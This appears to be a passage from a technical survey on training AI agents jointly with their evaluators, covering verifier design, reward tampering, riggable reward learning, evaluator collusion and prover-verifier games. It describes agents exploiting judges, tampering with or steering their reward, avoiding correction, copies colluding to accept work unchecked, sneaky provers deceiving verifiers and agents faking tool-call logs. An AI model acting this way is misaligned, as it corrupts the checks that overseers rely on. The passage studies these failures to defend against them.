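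However, one final model both wrote and checked these proofs. This was partly by design. Shao and colleagues had found that an agent asked to assess its own proof tended to call it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found errors. They therefore trained the agent to follow each proof with an analysis of it, using the reward

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_analysis)

where R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. R_analysis is high if the agent's own score matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier approves of the analysis. An agent that writes a worthless proof and admits it can earn 0.24, while one that writes the same proof and claims full marks earns 0. A correct proof with an accurate analysis earns 1.

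This gives the agent a reason to look for its own errors and fix them, but it also passes much of the evaluator's training on to the agent. By the end, there was no longer a separate evaluator that was ahead of the agent. Shao and colleagues did not report a comparison run with a frozen verifier, so the competition results cannot show how much the verifier's extra training contributed. The results are good evidence for the whole system, but much weaker evidence that the verifier would stay ahead of an agent that kept improving.

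### Expert notes, repaired proofs and old outputs

Kong and colleagues added their verifier's training signals one at a time, which makes it easier to see what each contributed. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two, so a verifier can't score well on it by accepting or rejecting everything.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced score |
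|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 35 billion parameters | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Trained with a reward for verdicts | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward also covers explanations | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| All eight passes must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

The full training set had about 2,000 expert annotations. The experts read each proof to the end, because the first error is often an easily fixed slip and the fatal error comes later. They marked which errors were fatal and suggested corrections.

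More annotations made the verifier worse overall. To save the experts' time, Kong and colleagues had chosen proofs on which repeated verdicts disagreed. Most of these proofs contained errors, so the verifier became too strict and rejected over 40% of the valid ones. A developer who sends only the hardest cases to experts may therefore need to find valid examples elsewhere.

Kong and colleagues had the models that wrote the flawed proofs revise them using the experts' suggestions, and kept about 1,200 revisions that stronger models judged correct. This produced the largest improvement in the table. The method is the reverse of Cooper's, which corrupts right answers, and it probably also makes style less useful for telling good work from bad.

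A developer can also plant errors in good proofs, for instance by removing a case or reversing an inequality. This takes little effort, because the program that plants an error can also record its location. However, an agent under training tends to produce errors that its evaluator misses, and planted errors are not selected in this way, so a verifier may become excellent at finding reversed inequalities and still accept a subtle misuse of a theorem.

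Old outputs from the agent contain errors that once fooled the evaluator, and they are already labeled. Mixing some of them into each training round helps keep the evaluator from forgetting those errors, which would let the agent return to an earlier exploit. Old outputs can't replace new ones, though, as Singh and colleagues' comparison of old and current programs showed.

Kong and colleagues tested their verifier on a fixed set of proofs and did not train an agent against it. Their table shows which signals make a better verifier, but an agent trained on its verdicts might still learn to write flawed proofs like the 15% that all eight passes missed.

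### Learning from a reference solution

Experts are expensive, but many problems come with a published solution. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) use these solutions to train a verifier without human feedback on its criticisms. A model that cannot find the flaw in an attempt on its own can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution. This may also correct some of the blind spots that remain after repeated passes.

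One method trains a verifier by using the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the problem, the agent's attempt and the reference solution, while the student sees only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a verdict and feedback, and training moves the student's probabilities for each continuation closer to the teacher's. A second reward encourages correct verdicts. After training, the verifier works without reference solutions.

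The student has to practise on its own writing. When Wu and Raghunathan trained it only to copy feedback the teacher had written, it did not improve. They think a student trained this way struggles to continue once its text departs from the teacher's, because it has never practised doing so.

In tests of the verifier, the agent wrote a solution, the verifier accepted it or explained what was wrong, and the agent tried again, for up to 20 rounds. The agent and the verifier both started from a model with 8 billion parameters. On problems that this model solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. A trained verifier with only 1.7 billion parameters did about as well as the untrained one with 8 billion, so the extra training can save compute later.

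Better verdicts explain only part of the gain. In another test, Wu and Raghunathan replaced all the verdicts with correct ones and varied only the feedback. On the same group of problems, an untrained verifier's feedback raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points over just stating that the solution was wrong, and the trained verifier's feedback added another 3.2 points.

They also tried to imitate DeepSeek's meta-verification by having GPT-5.2 grade the verifier's feedback, and found little effect. This suggests that a strong general-purpose model can't simply replace a trained meta-verifier. It doesn't refute Shao and colleagues, who trained their meta-verifier on expert grades and used it for proofs.

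Next, Wu and Raghunathan froze the verifier and trained the agent with the verifier's feedback in the loop. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these problems had stopped improving the agent, but this training raised its accuracy on the first attempt, before any feedback, from 36.7% to 47.7%. On problems that the original model had failed in all 32 attempts, first-attempt accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7%.

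Most of these gains did not depend on the verifier's special training. In a comparison run, the agent gave itself feedback and never saw a reference solution. The figures below are averages over both groups of problems.

| How the agent trained | First attempt | After 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, with its own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
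| In the loop, with the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

On the first attempt, the agent gained 7.5 points with the trained verifier and 6.1 points when it was its own critic. The trained verifier made a larger difference after 20 rounds, when it added almost 4 points.

The agent's reward also came from matching its last answer to the known answer, not from the verifier, so the agent gained nothing by persuading the verifier to accept a wrong solution. This is a sensible way to use an imperfect evaluator when the answers are known, but it doesn't show whether the verifier would stay effective if the agent were trained on its verdicts.

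### Tools that only the judge can use

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) suggests widening the evaluator's advantage by giving the judge tools that the agent lacks. For example, the judge could run code to check a mathematical answer that the agent has to reach by reasoning, or use a physics engine to check a prediction. Simonds and colleagues did not test this, but their experiments with judges that had no tools show why it might help.

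In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters judged its own attempts at a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The judge's parameters were frozen during training. With three of the four prompts tested, the agent learned to exploit the judge, which began to accept many wrong answers. Only the most explicit prompt prevented this. A short program can check answers to this puzzle exactly, and the agent's wording would not affect the result.

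In another experiment, GPT-4o judged an agent that was better than it at integration. GPT-4o solved 42% of the problems in a university competition and the agent solved 50%, yet training on GPT-4o's verdicts raised the agent's score to 67%. The exam has only 20 problems, so the exact gain is uncertain, but a judge can evidently be useful without being the better solver. A judge can check an integral by differentiating it, which is usually much easier than finding the integral. With algebra software, it could do this reliably for far harder integrals.

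Most work can be only partly checked in this way. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore divides each evaluation into separate criteria. A program checks those with a definite target, such as whether the response gives a particular time, and a language model judges the rest. An agent can then mislead the language model only on the criteria that need judgment.

Programs can also make consistent mistakes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audited widely used programs that check mathematical answers and found that their reliability varied by 41 percentage points, mostly because of how they handled spaces. It also found an error that makes a checker accept wrong answers because of their size. Running the checker again can't reveal such an error because it occurs every time, and an agent that comes across it can exploit it reliably. Developers should test a tool on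 known wrong answers before they rely on it to give an evaluator an advantage.

### Kimi K2's critic

All these signals are hardest to get for tasks like creative writing, which have no reference solution and no program to check them. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an attempt to borrow signals from other tasks. For open-ended requests, Kimi K2, a Moonshot AI language model with about a trillion parameters, writes several responses and then acts as a critic, comparing them in pairs. It follows written criteria, some of which are meant to prevent reward hacking.

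The developers first train the critic on preference data. During reinforcement learning, they keep updating it on the agent's latest attempts at tasks with checkable results. They hope that training on these tasks will also improve its judgment of subjective work such as writing, and that regular updates will keep it effective as the agent changes.

Kimi K2 uses this approach at a large scale, but the report's main evaluations don't test it. They compare the finished model with its competitors, so they can't separate the critic's contribution from the rest of the training. Kimi K2 did well in creative writing, but that could be due to its size, its data or the original preference training. The same model also serves as both agent and critic, so updates meant for the critic change the agent too. A fairer test would train two critics, one with the checkable tasks and one without, and see which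 agrees better with human readers about the agent's newest stories and essays.

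## Keeping the agent from shaping what the evaluator learns

If the evaluator in joint training learns from data that depend on the agent's behaviour, the agent can earn more reward by changing the evaluator instead of improving its work. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that trains on its user's reported satisfaction. The assistant could raise its ratings by being more useful or by gradually making the user easier to please.

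As with other exploits, the agent can shape what the evaluator learns without planning to, as long as it collects the extra reward later in the same episode. Expert labels and other extra signals for the evaluator are less useful if the agent can influence them.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns what it should be rewarded for while it tries to earn that reward. The paper uses the term "learning process" for the rule that turns the agent's experience into a reward function. In joint training, the evaluator's updates serve as the learning process.

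A learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function is a fact about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but cannot change. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where h is the history of the agent's actions and observations, R a reward function, and μ a possible environment, with the sum running over all environments. The agent's actions affect what it knows about the environment, but they do not appear in P(R | μ), which links the environment to the correct reward.

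The second property is weaker. A process is unriggable if the reward function it produces, averaged over all possible outcomes, is the same whatever the agent does. Otherwise it is riggable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. A child told to become a banker can earn 10, and one told to become a doctor can earn only 1. The kind of learning process depends on what the child believes about the parents.

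| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the last row, the child chooses its own reward by choosing whom to ask. An agent could do the same if it could choose whether to send its work to a strict or a lenient grader and the evaluator learned from that grader's labels.

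In the middle row, the child cannot improve its odds, so the process is unriggable. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the answer depends on which parent the child asks, so the child cannot merely be discovering a fact about the world.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns the point if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, which makes the process unriggable. The agent will still swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

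### What the conditions demand in practice

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse, that any unriggable process leads to the same best behaviour as some uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough. This is only mildly reassuring, because the equivalent process may use reward functions that nobody intended. In the equivalent process they construct for the middle row of the table, if both parents say "banker", the reward is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

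Their other results concern how much an agent will give up to steer its own learning. Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother loses the child 1 point whatever it becomes. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 after asking the father. Yet under either reward function, the child would get 1 more point by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes such a choice, and that every riggable process would lead to such a choice if its reward functions were suitably relabelled.

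They also propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function somebody puts in an envelope an hour from now. The agent could write that function itself. If the instruction refers instead to what would have been in the envelope had the agent never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

To test this, Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents in a small grid with the money, a stethoscope and both parents in different squares. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The counterfactual agent used the reward function that the mother would have stated, which the researchers treated as correct.

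| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its own estimate of its reward | Its correct reward | The counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visit the mother for an answer it could predict, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Ask the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

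The second row is the most worrying for joint training. As long as the agent doesn't ask anyone, its reward function stays an even mix of banker and doctor, so the agent avoids the question that would correct it. These agents had only 36 possible states and learned by trial and error, so the behaviour does not require sophisticated reasoning.

The conditions are very hard to meet in practice. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and joint training is meant to allow such modifications. The counterfactual remedy also has drawbacks. A rough equivalent in joint training would be to train the evaluator only on what a fixed reference agent writes, but Singh and colleagues' verifier did worse without current data. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that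 a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the reference behaviour.

The same paper describes a less demanding remedy, in which the agent judges its plans by its current reward function. In the paper's example, an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent visits, but the agent can also change the reward function's settings itself. An agent that maximises whatever reward it will receive changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds give reward. An agent that plans with its current reward function, but foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks. If it ignores this effect instead, it has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

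Many training loops for language models come close to this last design. In Cooper, the reward model scores each solution before its own next update, and the solution receives no further reward, so any change it causes in the reward model cannot raise its score. The agent's outputs still affect the evaluator's data as a side effect, as Casper and colleagues describe, but the reward does not directly encourage the agent to choose outputs for that effect. The incentive can return when the evaluator changes within an episode, for example because it remembers earlier exchanges with the agent.

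### A gate on the reward model's data

An evaluator can also learn to score an exploit highly from accurate records of the agent's rewards. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) trained agents in four small grids and three simulated robot tasks whose rewards contained loopholes. In one grid, the agent is supposed to push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious 5 points each time the agent presses it. A reward model learns to predict the rewards the agent receives. If it learns from all of them, it soon predicts 5 points for that cell and so scores the exploit highly.

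Their remedy is a gate that decides which experiences enter the training data for both the agent and the reward model:

1. If the reward is close to the reward model's prediction, the program accepts the experience.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It simulates how each copy would behave and scores the results with the current reward model, which stays frozen during the comparison.
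4. It accepts the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other copy. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

The score of a simulated run of n steps is

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

where R is the reward model's prediction for taking action a in situation s, Q estimates all the reward still to come after the simulation ends, and γ (slightly below 1) makes later rewards count for less. If these scores are always within ε of the true value, the gate rejects any experience that would lower the agent's true performance by more than 2ε. It also never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The guarantee is only as good as the reward model, and nothing ensures that ε is small.

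Training the copies ahead is essential. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the agent before and after a single step, the check did not reliably prevent reward hacking. The agent's behaviour changed only after its value estimates had begun to favour the exploit, and by then the reward model was also giving it high rewards. Discarding every experience with a surprising reward kept the agent from reaching the best performance, because some of the surprises were useful.

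In all seven tasks, agents trained with the gate performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. To find out how much the gate contributed, Opryshko and colleagues also froze the reward model after its initial training and let the agent learn from its predictions without a gate. This simpler method matched training on the true reward in five of the seven.

The frozen reward model failed badly in a grid where the shortest route crosses a forbidden cell and a supervisor punishes the agent for using it. The supervisor was always present in the initial training data but only half the time afterwards. Nine of the ten runs with the frozen model did worse than the worst run with the true reward, while the gated agents were unaffected. The frozen model also failed in a tomato-watering task, but that comparison is unfair because the gate had access to an accurate simulation of the world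 and the frozen model did not. In one of the ten runs of a walking task, the agent exploited the frozen model's errors until the predicted reward was far above what the agent could actually achieve.

Only one of the seven tasks therefore gives clear evidence that the gate works better than plain freezing. Both methods require initial data free of reward hacking, and the gate made no difference without any initial training. The gate also cannot reject a loophole that the reward model has already learned to reward. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with the gate, and the slowdown could be much greater for a large language model, since each check requires two short training runs. A developer might be able to check whole batches of new data this way, but Opryshko and colleagues tested only single experiences.

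### When the evaluator learns to stop checking

Even if the agent cannot alter the evaluator's labels, a poorly chosen reward can teach the evaluator to accept work without checking it. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a game between two copies of the same language model. In each of ten episodes, both copies solve a task with software tools, exchange messages, and then accept or reject each other's work. The rules allow a copy to accept only after it has received the complete log of the other's tool calls. In the main version, the copies can exchange only about 1,000 characters, while a typical log has 3,000 to 17,000, so the rules permit them only to reject.

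After each episode, both copies find out whether their verdicts were correct, and each writes a private note that it keeps for later episodes. Since the work is right about 87% of the time, a copy that follows the rules learns after most episodes that its verdict was wrong. No copy of the untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, accepted the work without the log in the first episode, but every copy had done so by the sixth.

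The notes appear to cause the change. In records from an earlier study of the same game, 98 of 100 copies of this model wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. Luo and colleagues call it collusion when both copies accept without evidence, even if neither proposes a deal or intends to deceive anyone.

A natural remedy is to punish the acceptance of bad work more heavily. Suppose the work is right with probability p and the evaluator has no evidence about it. Accepting earns +1 if the work is right and −(1 + L) if it is wrong, where L is an extra penalty for the harm done. Rejecting earns −1 if the work is right and +1 if it is wrong. The expected rewards are

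accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + L)

reject: −p + (1 − p)

Accepting is better when 2p > (1 − p)(2 + L). Collecting the terms in p gives p(4 + L) > 2 + L, so the threshold is

p = (2 + L) / (4 + L)

Without an extra penalty, the threshold is 1/2, so blind acceptance is the better choice whenever the work is more often right than wrong. The penalty L must exceed (4p − 2)/(1 − p) to make rejection the better choice. This bound is about 11.4 at p = 0.87, 36 at p = 0.95 and 196 at p = 0.99.

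The incentive to stop checking therefore grows as the agent improves, which is also when its remaining errors may be hardest to find. A developer would have to keep raising the penalty, but a very large penalty lets a few rare failures dominate the training signal. The calculation uses only the evaluator's own reward, so it also applies when one system evaluates another without being evaluated itself.

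### Rewarding the evidence

PROVE, the training method that Luo and colleagues propose, makes the reward depend on whether the evidence arrived.

| Evidence | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received | Matches the truth | +1 |
| Complete log received | Does not match the truth | −1 |
| No complete log | Reject | 0 |
| No complete log | Accept | −1 |

Without the log, rejecting earns 1 point more than accepting, whatever the value of p. Rejecting everything is still not the best strategy, because a correct verdict on work with a complete log earns more than a refusal to judge.

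A simple program decides whether the log arrived. It removes the spaces, cuts the log into pieces of 50 characters, and looks for each piece in the other copy's messages. If it finds exact matches for at least 99% of the pieces, the log counts as received. During training, both copies still saw the misleading feedback in the game, and only the reward used for the parameter updates changed.

After 192 training games of six episodes each, collusion on new tasks fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%. The copies solved 86.5% of their own tasks, compared with 87.0% before training. In a test closer to one system evaluating another, Luo and colleagues paired a trained copy with an untrained one. The trained copy accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained copy in the same position.

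A model that rejected everything would have scored zero, so the fall to 1.0% is less impressive than it looks. The version of the game in which the log can be sent is a better test. There, the trained copies accepted about 92% of the work that came with a complete log, the same as before training, so they had not simply learned to reject. But acceptances without the log still made up 33.0% of all verdicts, down from 47.5%. These figures include some work that did come with a complete log, because the strict text match missed logs in a slightly different format. With a looser match, the share fell from 35.0% before training to 21.0% after.

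Training the copies to judge also affected how well they solved tasks, as in other shared networks. When Luo and colleagues left the task-solving steps out of the training, task success after four updates was 80.8%, compared with 86.7% when they rewarded those steps for correct answers. Collusion was also higher, at 25.0% of episodes compared with 8.3%. A developer who trains a shared network to be a stricter evaluator should also keep training it on the task.

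All these results come from one game, one trained model and ten sequences of new tasks. They also come from two peers checking each other rather than an agent and a separate evaluator with its own parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over.

### Choosing the evaluator's data, labels and reward

The agent can affect which examples train the evaluator even when it cannot influence their labels. In Cooper, for example, an agent that stopped solving a type of problem would stop the reward model's training on that type, because each update needs a correct solution. To prevent this, the developer can choose the problems in advance, draw outputs for labelling at random, and add examples of work that the agent no longer produces.

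The developer can also choose the mix of right and wrong work in the evaluator's training. If half of the examples are wrong, p is 1/2 and blind acceptance no longer earns more than blind rejection, even without a penalty. The developer could corrupt some examples deliberately to supply the missing errors. But the evaluator may then become too strict, as Kong and colleagues' verifier did. An evaluator with a memory could also relearn the real proportion while in use, as the copies in the game did.

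Labels are harder to protect if the agent acts in the same environment where people or programs produce them. Decoupled approval, a method from Uesato and colleagues, separates the action the agent takes from the action it is graded on. In each situation, the agent samples two actions independently. It carries out the first, but the supervisor grades only the second, and the update changes only the probability of the second.

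Suppose honest work deserves a grade of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but carrying out the tampering adds 5 to the next grade, whichever action is being graded. In ordinary training, the agent is graded on the action it carries out, so tampering earns 5 and honest work earns 1. Now suppose the graded action is chosen independently of the one carried out, and the agent tampers half the time. The tampering then adds an average of 2.5 to the grade for either action, so honest work earns 3.5 and tampering earns 2.5, the same 1-point difference as without any tampering.

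Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering doesn't change the expected update as long as it adds the same amount to every grade. In a simulated three-dimensional environment, standard agents learned to tamper, while the decoupled agents avoided it and still did their tasks well. For evaluators that read arguments, it is a strong assumption that tampering affects every grade equally. If an agent persuades a grader that one kind of flawed proof is sound, only that kind of proof gets a higher grade, and drawing the actions separately doesn't remove the advantage. The supervisor must also be able to judge an action's long-term consequences before anyone has seen them.

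The last choice is what to reward the evaluator for. If the reward depends on evidence, the agent must not be able to interfere with how that evidence is checked. Luo and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents faked tool calls in their own records during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and suggest using tools that sign their results, or logs that the agent can add to but not edit.

Such a check shows that the log arrived, but not that the evaluator read it. Once the log has arrived, the PROVE reward again depends only on whether the verdict matches the truth. At p = 0.87, an evaluator that accepted everything with a complete log would average a reward of 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74. According to the published percentages, about 7 of the 108 pieces of work that the trained copies accepted with a complete log were wrong. Rewarding the evaluator for correctly explaining its verdict, as DeepSeekMath-V2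 does through meta-verification, would reduce the reward for accepting work without reading the log. A developer could also plant errors that are visible only in the log and measure how many the evaluator reports.

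## Choosing the order, speed and compute of the updates

Joint training can fail even when the evaluator learns from reliable labels and has an incentive to check the work. The developer must also choose which system to update first, how large and frequent the updates should be, and how much compute to use for each verdict. These choices can determine whether the two systems improve together, cycle without improving, or stop learning.

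### A game with two numbers

The smallest example uses one number for each system, x for the agent and y for the evaluator, and one function:

f = xy

The agent changes x to make f smaller, and the evaluator changes y to make f larger. When both numbers are zero, neither side can gain by moving alone, so that is the balance point. The slope of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. With a step size of 0.1, one update gives

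x′ = x − 0.1y and y′ = y + 0.1x

If both sides update at once from the old values, the cross terms cancel and

x′² + y′² = 1.01 · (x² + y²)

Every update therefore moves the pair slightly farther from the balance point, so it spirals outward. After 100 updates, its distance is √(1.01¹⁰⁰), or 1.64, times what it was at the start. If we change only the order of the updates, so that the two sides take turns and y's update uses the new x, the pair circles the balance point at nearly the same distance forever.

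The table gives the distance after 100 rounds of updates, starting from x = y = 1.

| Schedule | Distance, as a multiple of the starting distance |
|---|---|
| Both at once | 1.64 |
| In turn, the agent first | Always between 0.95 and 1 |
| Both at once, with steps five times as large for the evaluator | About 11.5 |
| Both at once, with an extra term for the evaluator | 0.12 |

The third row shows that a faster evaluator can make the result worse. While x is positive, increasing y always increases f, so the evaluator has no best value of y to converge to, and faster updates only make it overshoot further.

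In the last row, the evaluator adds an extra term, −0.25y², to f before maximising. The evaluator's slope becomes x − 0.5y, so each update now also shrinks y by 5%. The agent's rule stays the same, but the distance falls to about an eighth of its starting value. The extra term also gives the evaluator a best response, y = 2x, so a fast evaluator now helps. If the developer trains the evaluator all the way to its best response before each update of the agent, the agent's update becomes x′ = x − 0.1 · 2x = 0.8x, and x falls to about a tenth of its starting value in ten updates.

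This example shows how a term that applies only to the evaluator can stabilise training. It does not prove that the same would work for language models, which have billions of parameters and learn from noisy rewards. With language models, the agent's and evaluator's objectives are also not always opposed, since a right answer that the evaluator accepts serves both objectives.

### What GAN research found about speed

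These ideas come from research on GANs, whose developers met the same problems years earlier. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) analysed a GAN with only two parameters that behaves like the xy game near its balance point. The real data all lie at zero, the generator always produces a single number, and the discriminator is a straight line through zero. When the generator and discriminator were updated simultaneously, they moved away from the balance point at any learning rate, but with alternating updates they went round it in stable cycles.

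In their explanation, the discriminator pushes the generator's number down while it is too high, and the discriminator's line gets steeper with every update. The line is steepest when the number reaches zero, so the number overshoots, and the same thing happens on the other side. Something similar could happen to an agent whose answers are too long. If the evaluator keeps increasing its penalty for length until the answers are the right length, the penalty is strongest just when the agent no longer needs it, and the answers become too short.

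One early remedy was to let the discriminator learn faster. The Wasserstein GAN updates the discriminator several times per generator update. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, instead gave each network its own learning rate. They reasoned that the discriminator has time to adapt if the generator changes slowly enough, but that a generator that changes too fast keeps pushing the discriminator into new regions before it has learned much about the old ones.

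The proof requires both learning rates to shrink over time, with the generator's shrinking faster. For example, if the discriminator's rate at update n is n^−0.6 and the generator's is n^−0.9, the generator's rate is about an eighth of the discriminator's at update 1,000 and a sixtieth at update one million. Under further assumptions, training then converges to a point where neither network can improve by making a small change while the other stays fixed. The method also gave better results than ordinary GAN training on four image datasets and one text dataset.

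Heusel and colleagues warn that the two learning rates cannot be compared directly, because a step by one network may disturb the other more than the reverse. In some cases, the generator can have the higher rate without disturbing the discriminator. A developer who trains an agent and an evaluator should therefore measure how much each phase of agent training lowers the evaluator's accuracy on new outputs, rather than rely on the ratio of their learning rates.

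The proof also assumes that the discriminator has a best response to every generator, and that this response changes smoothly as the generator changes. Mescheder and colleagues point out that their two-parameter GAN violates this assumption, as the plain xy game does. Neither separate learning rates nor Wasserstein GAN training with a fixed number of discriminator updates made the two-parameter GAN converge.

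A penalty on the discriminator's slope did work. In the two-parameter GAN, the slope is the discriminator's only parameter, so penalising its square has the same effect as the −0.25y² term. Mescheder and colleagues prove that penalties of this kind also make larger GANs converge if training starts close enough to the balance point. For an evaluator of language, the nearest equivalents are probably a KL penalty or a penalty on extreme scores, but the GAN proofs do not cover them.

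### Which side should commit first

A GAN's discriminator only has to keep up with the current generator, but an evaluator should ideally also stay effective against an agent that has had time to learn to exploit its weaknesses. In game theory, the evaluator would be the leader and the agent the follower. The leader chooses its strategy knowing that the follower will respond as well as it can, and the result is called a Stackelberg equilibrium.

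*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows which side should lead. In the game, a powerful network called the prover sends a message about a yes-or-no question to a weaker network, the verifier. The verifier is trained to answer correctly, and the prover is trained to make the verifier answer "yes" whatever the truth. They therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

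If the prover leads, it does best by sending uninformative messages. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose the right answer is "yes" half the time. If the messages contain no information, the verifier can do no better than assign 50% in every case, and the prover's loss is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier assign 90% when the right answer is "yes" and 10% otherwise, the prover's average loss rises to 1.20. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that nobody can tell what is true.

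If the verifier leads, it can commit to a strict check, such as accepting only a proof whose every step it can confirm. The prover's best response is then to supply a correct proof whenever one exists. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria in this version are exactly the reliable ways of checking. The verifier must choose its strategy before it sees the question, because otherwise it could settle on the right answer and ignore the prover.

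If neither side leads, reliable checking is still an equilibrium, but there are also bad equilibria. For instance, the verifier may ignore all messages, so the prover has no reason to send good ones.

The evaluator leads in this sense when its updates take into account how the agent will respond, which is different from training first. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) describes a method that does this directly, in which the verifier's update includes an estimate of how the prover would react. The prover has to learn faster than the verifier, so that it is always close to its best response when the verifier updates. This is the opposite of the GAN rule, in which the discriminator learns faster.

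An evaluator that updates faster than the agent gives it accurate rewards for what it is writing now. If the evaluator updates more slowly, it learns what happens after the agent has found the evaluator's weaknesses, and can be trained to remove them. A developer who wants both benefits can train the agent and the evaluator in long alternating turns, as long as they don't keep or deploy the agent in the state it reaches just after finding an exploit.

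The theory is also less settled than it first appeared. Hammond and Adam-Day show that the result of Anil and colleagues depends on narrow restrictions on the strategies and can fail without them. They show that it holds again in a game where the verifier can ask questions over several rounds and each side is scored on its worst case rather than its average. Their experiments did not use worst-case scoring, because worst cases are hard to find, or the exact correction to the verifier's update, because it takes too much compute for a large prover.

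Anil and colleagues also used a simpler method, alternating ordinary updates of the prover and the verifier. In one experiment, the verifier got five updates for each update of the prover. To test whether the trained verifier was robust, they froze it and kept training the prover against it, and in a second test they searched directly for messages it would accept. On two toy tasks, at least 99% of the verifier's "yes" answers were still right, whereas a verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated was wrong every time it said "yes". Language model developers can use the first test by periodically freezing a copy of the evaluator and training a spare agent against it.

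### Training in alternating rounds

At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the verifier-first order to language models from the GPT-4 family. The prover solved school mathematics problems, and a much smaller verifier judged the solutions. Each round had two phases:

1. The verifier learned to rank right solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds.
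2. The verifier was then frozen while the prover trained in two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it earned reward for right solutions that convinced the verifier. As the "sneaky" prover, it earned reward for wrong solutions that did.

The second phase stopped when the sneaky solutions had become as convincing as the helpful ones. Both models then returned to their starting parameters. The next round differed only in the verifier's training data, where solutions from the new provers replaced some of the older ones. (DeepSeekMath-V2 also trains its verifier first in each iteration, but carries parameters over.) Restarting takes extra compute, but the older solutions kept in the training data help prevent forgetting. The two models also trained on separate sets of problems.

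Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to deceive the verifier. The helpful prover solved more problems, and people who had 45 seconds to check its solutions judged them more accurately. The outcome depended heavily on the relative size of the prover and verifier.

| Verifier's compute, relative to the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers |
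| About 1/1,000 to 1/60 | The verifier became harder to deceive in later rounds |
| Equal | The prover became strong, but the verifier didn't become more robust and the solutions were hard to check |

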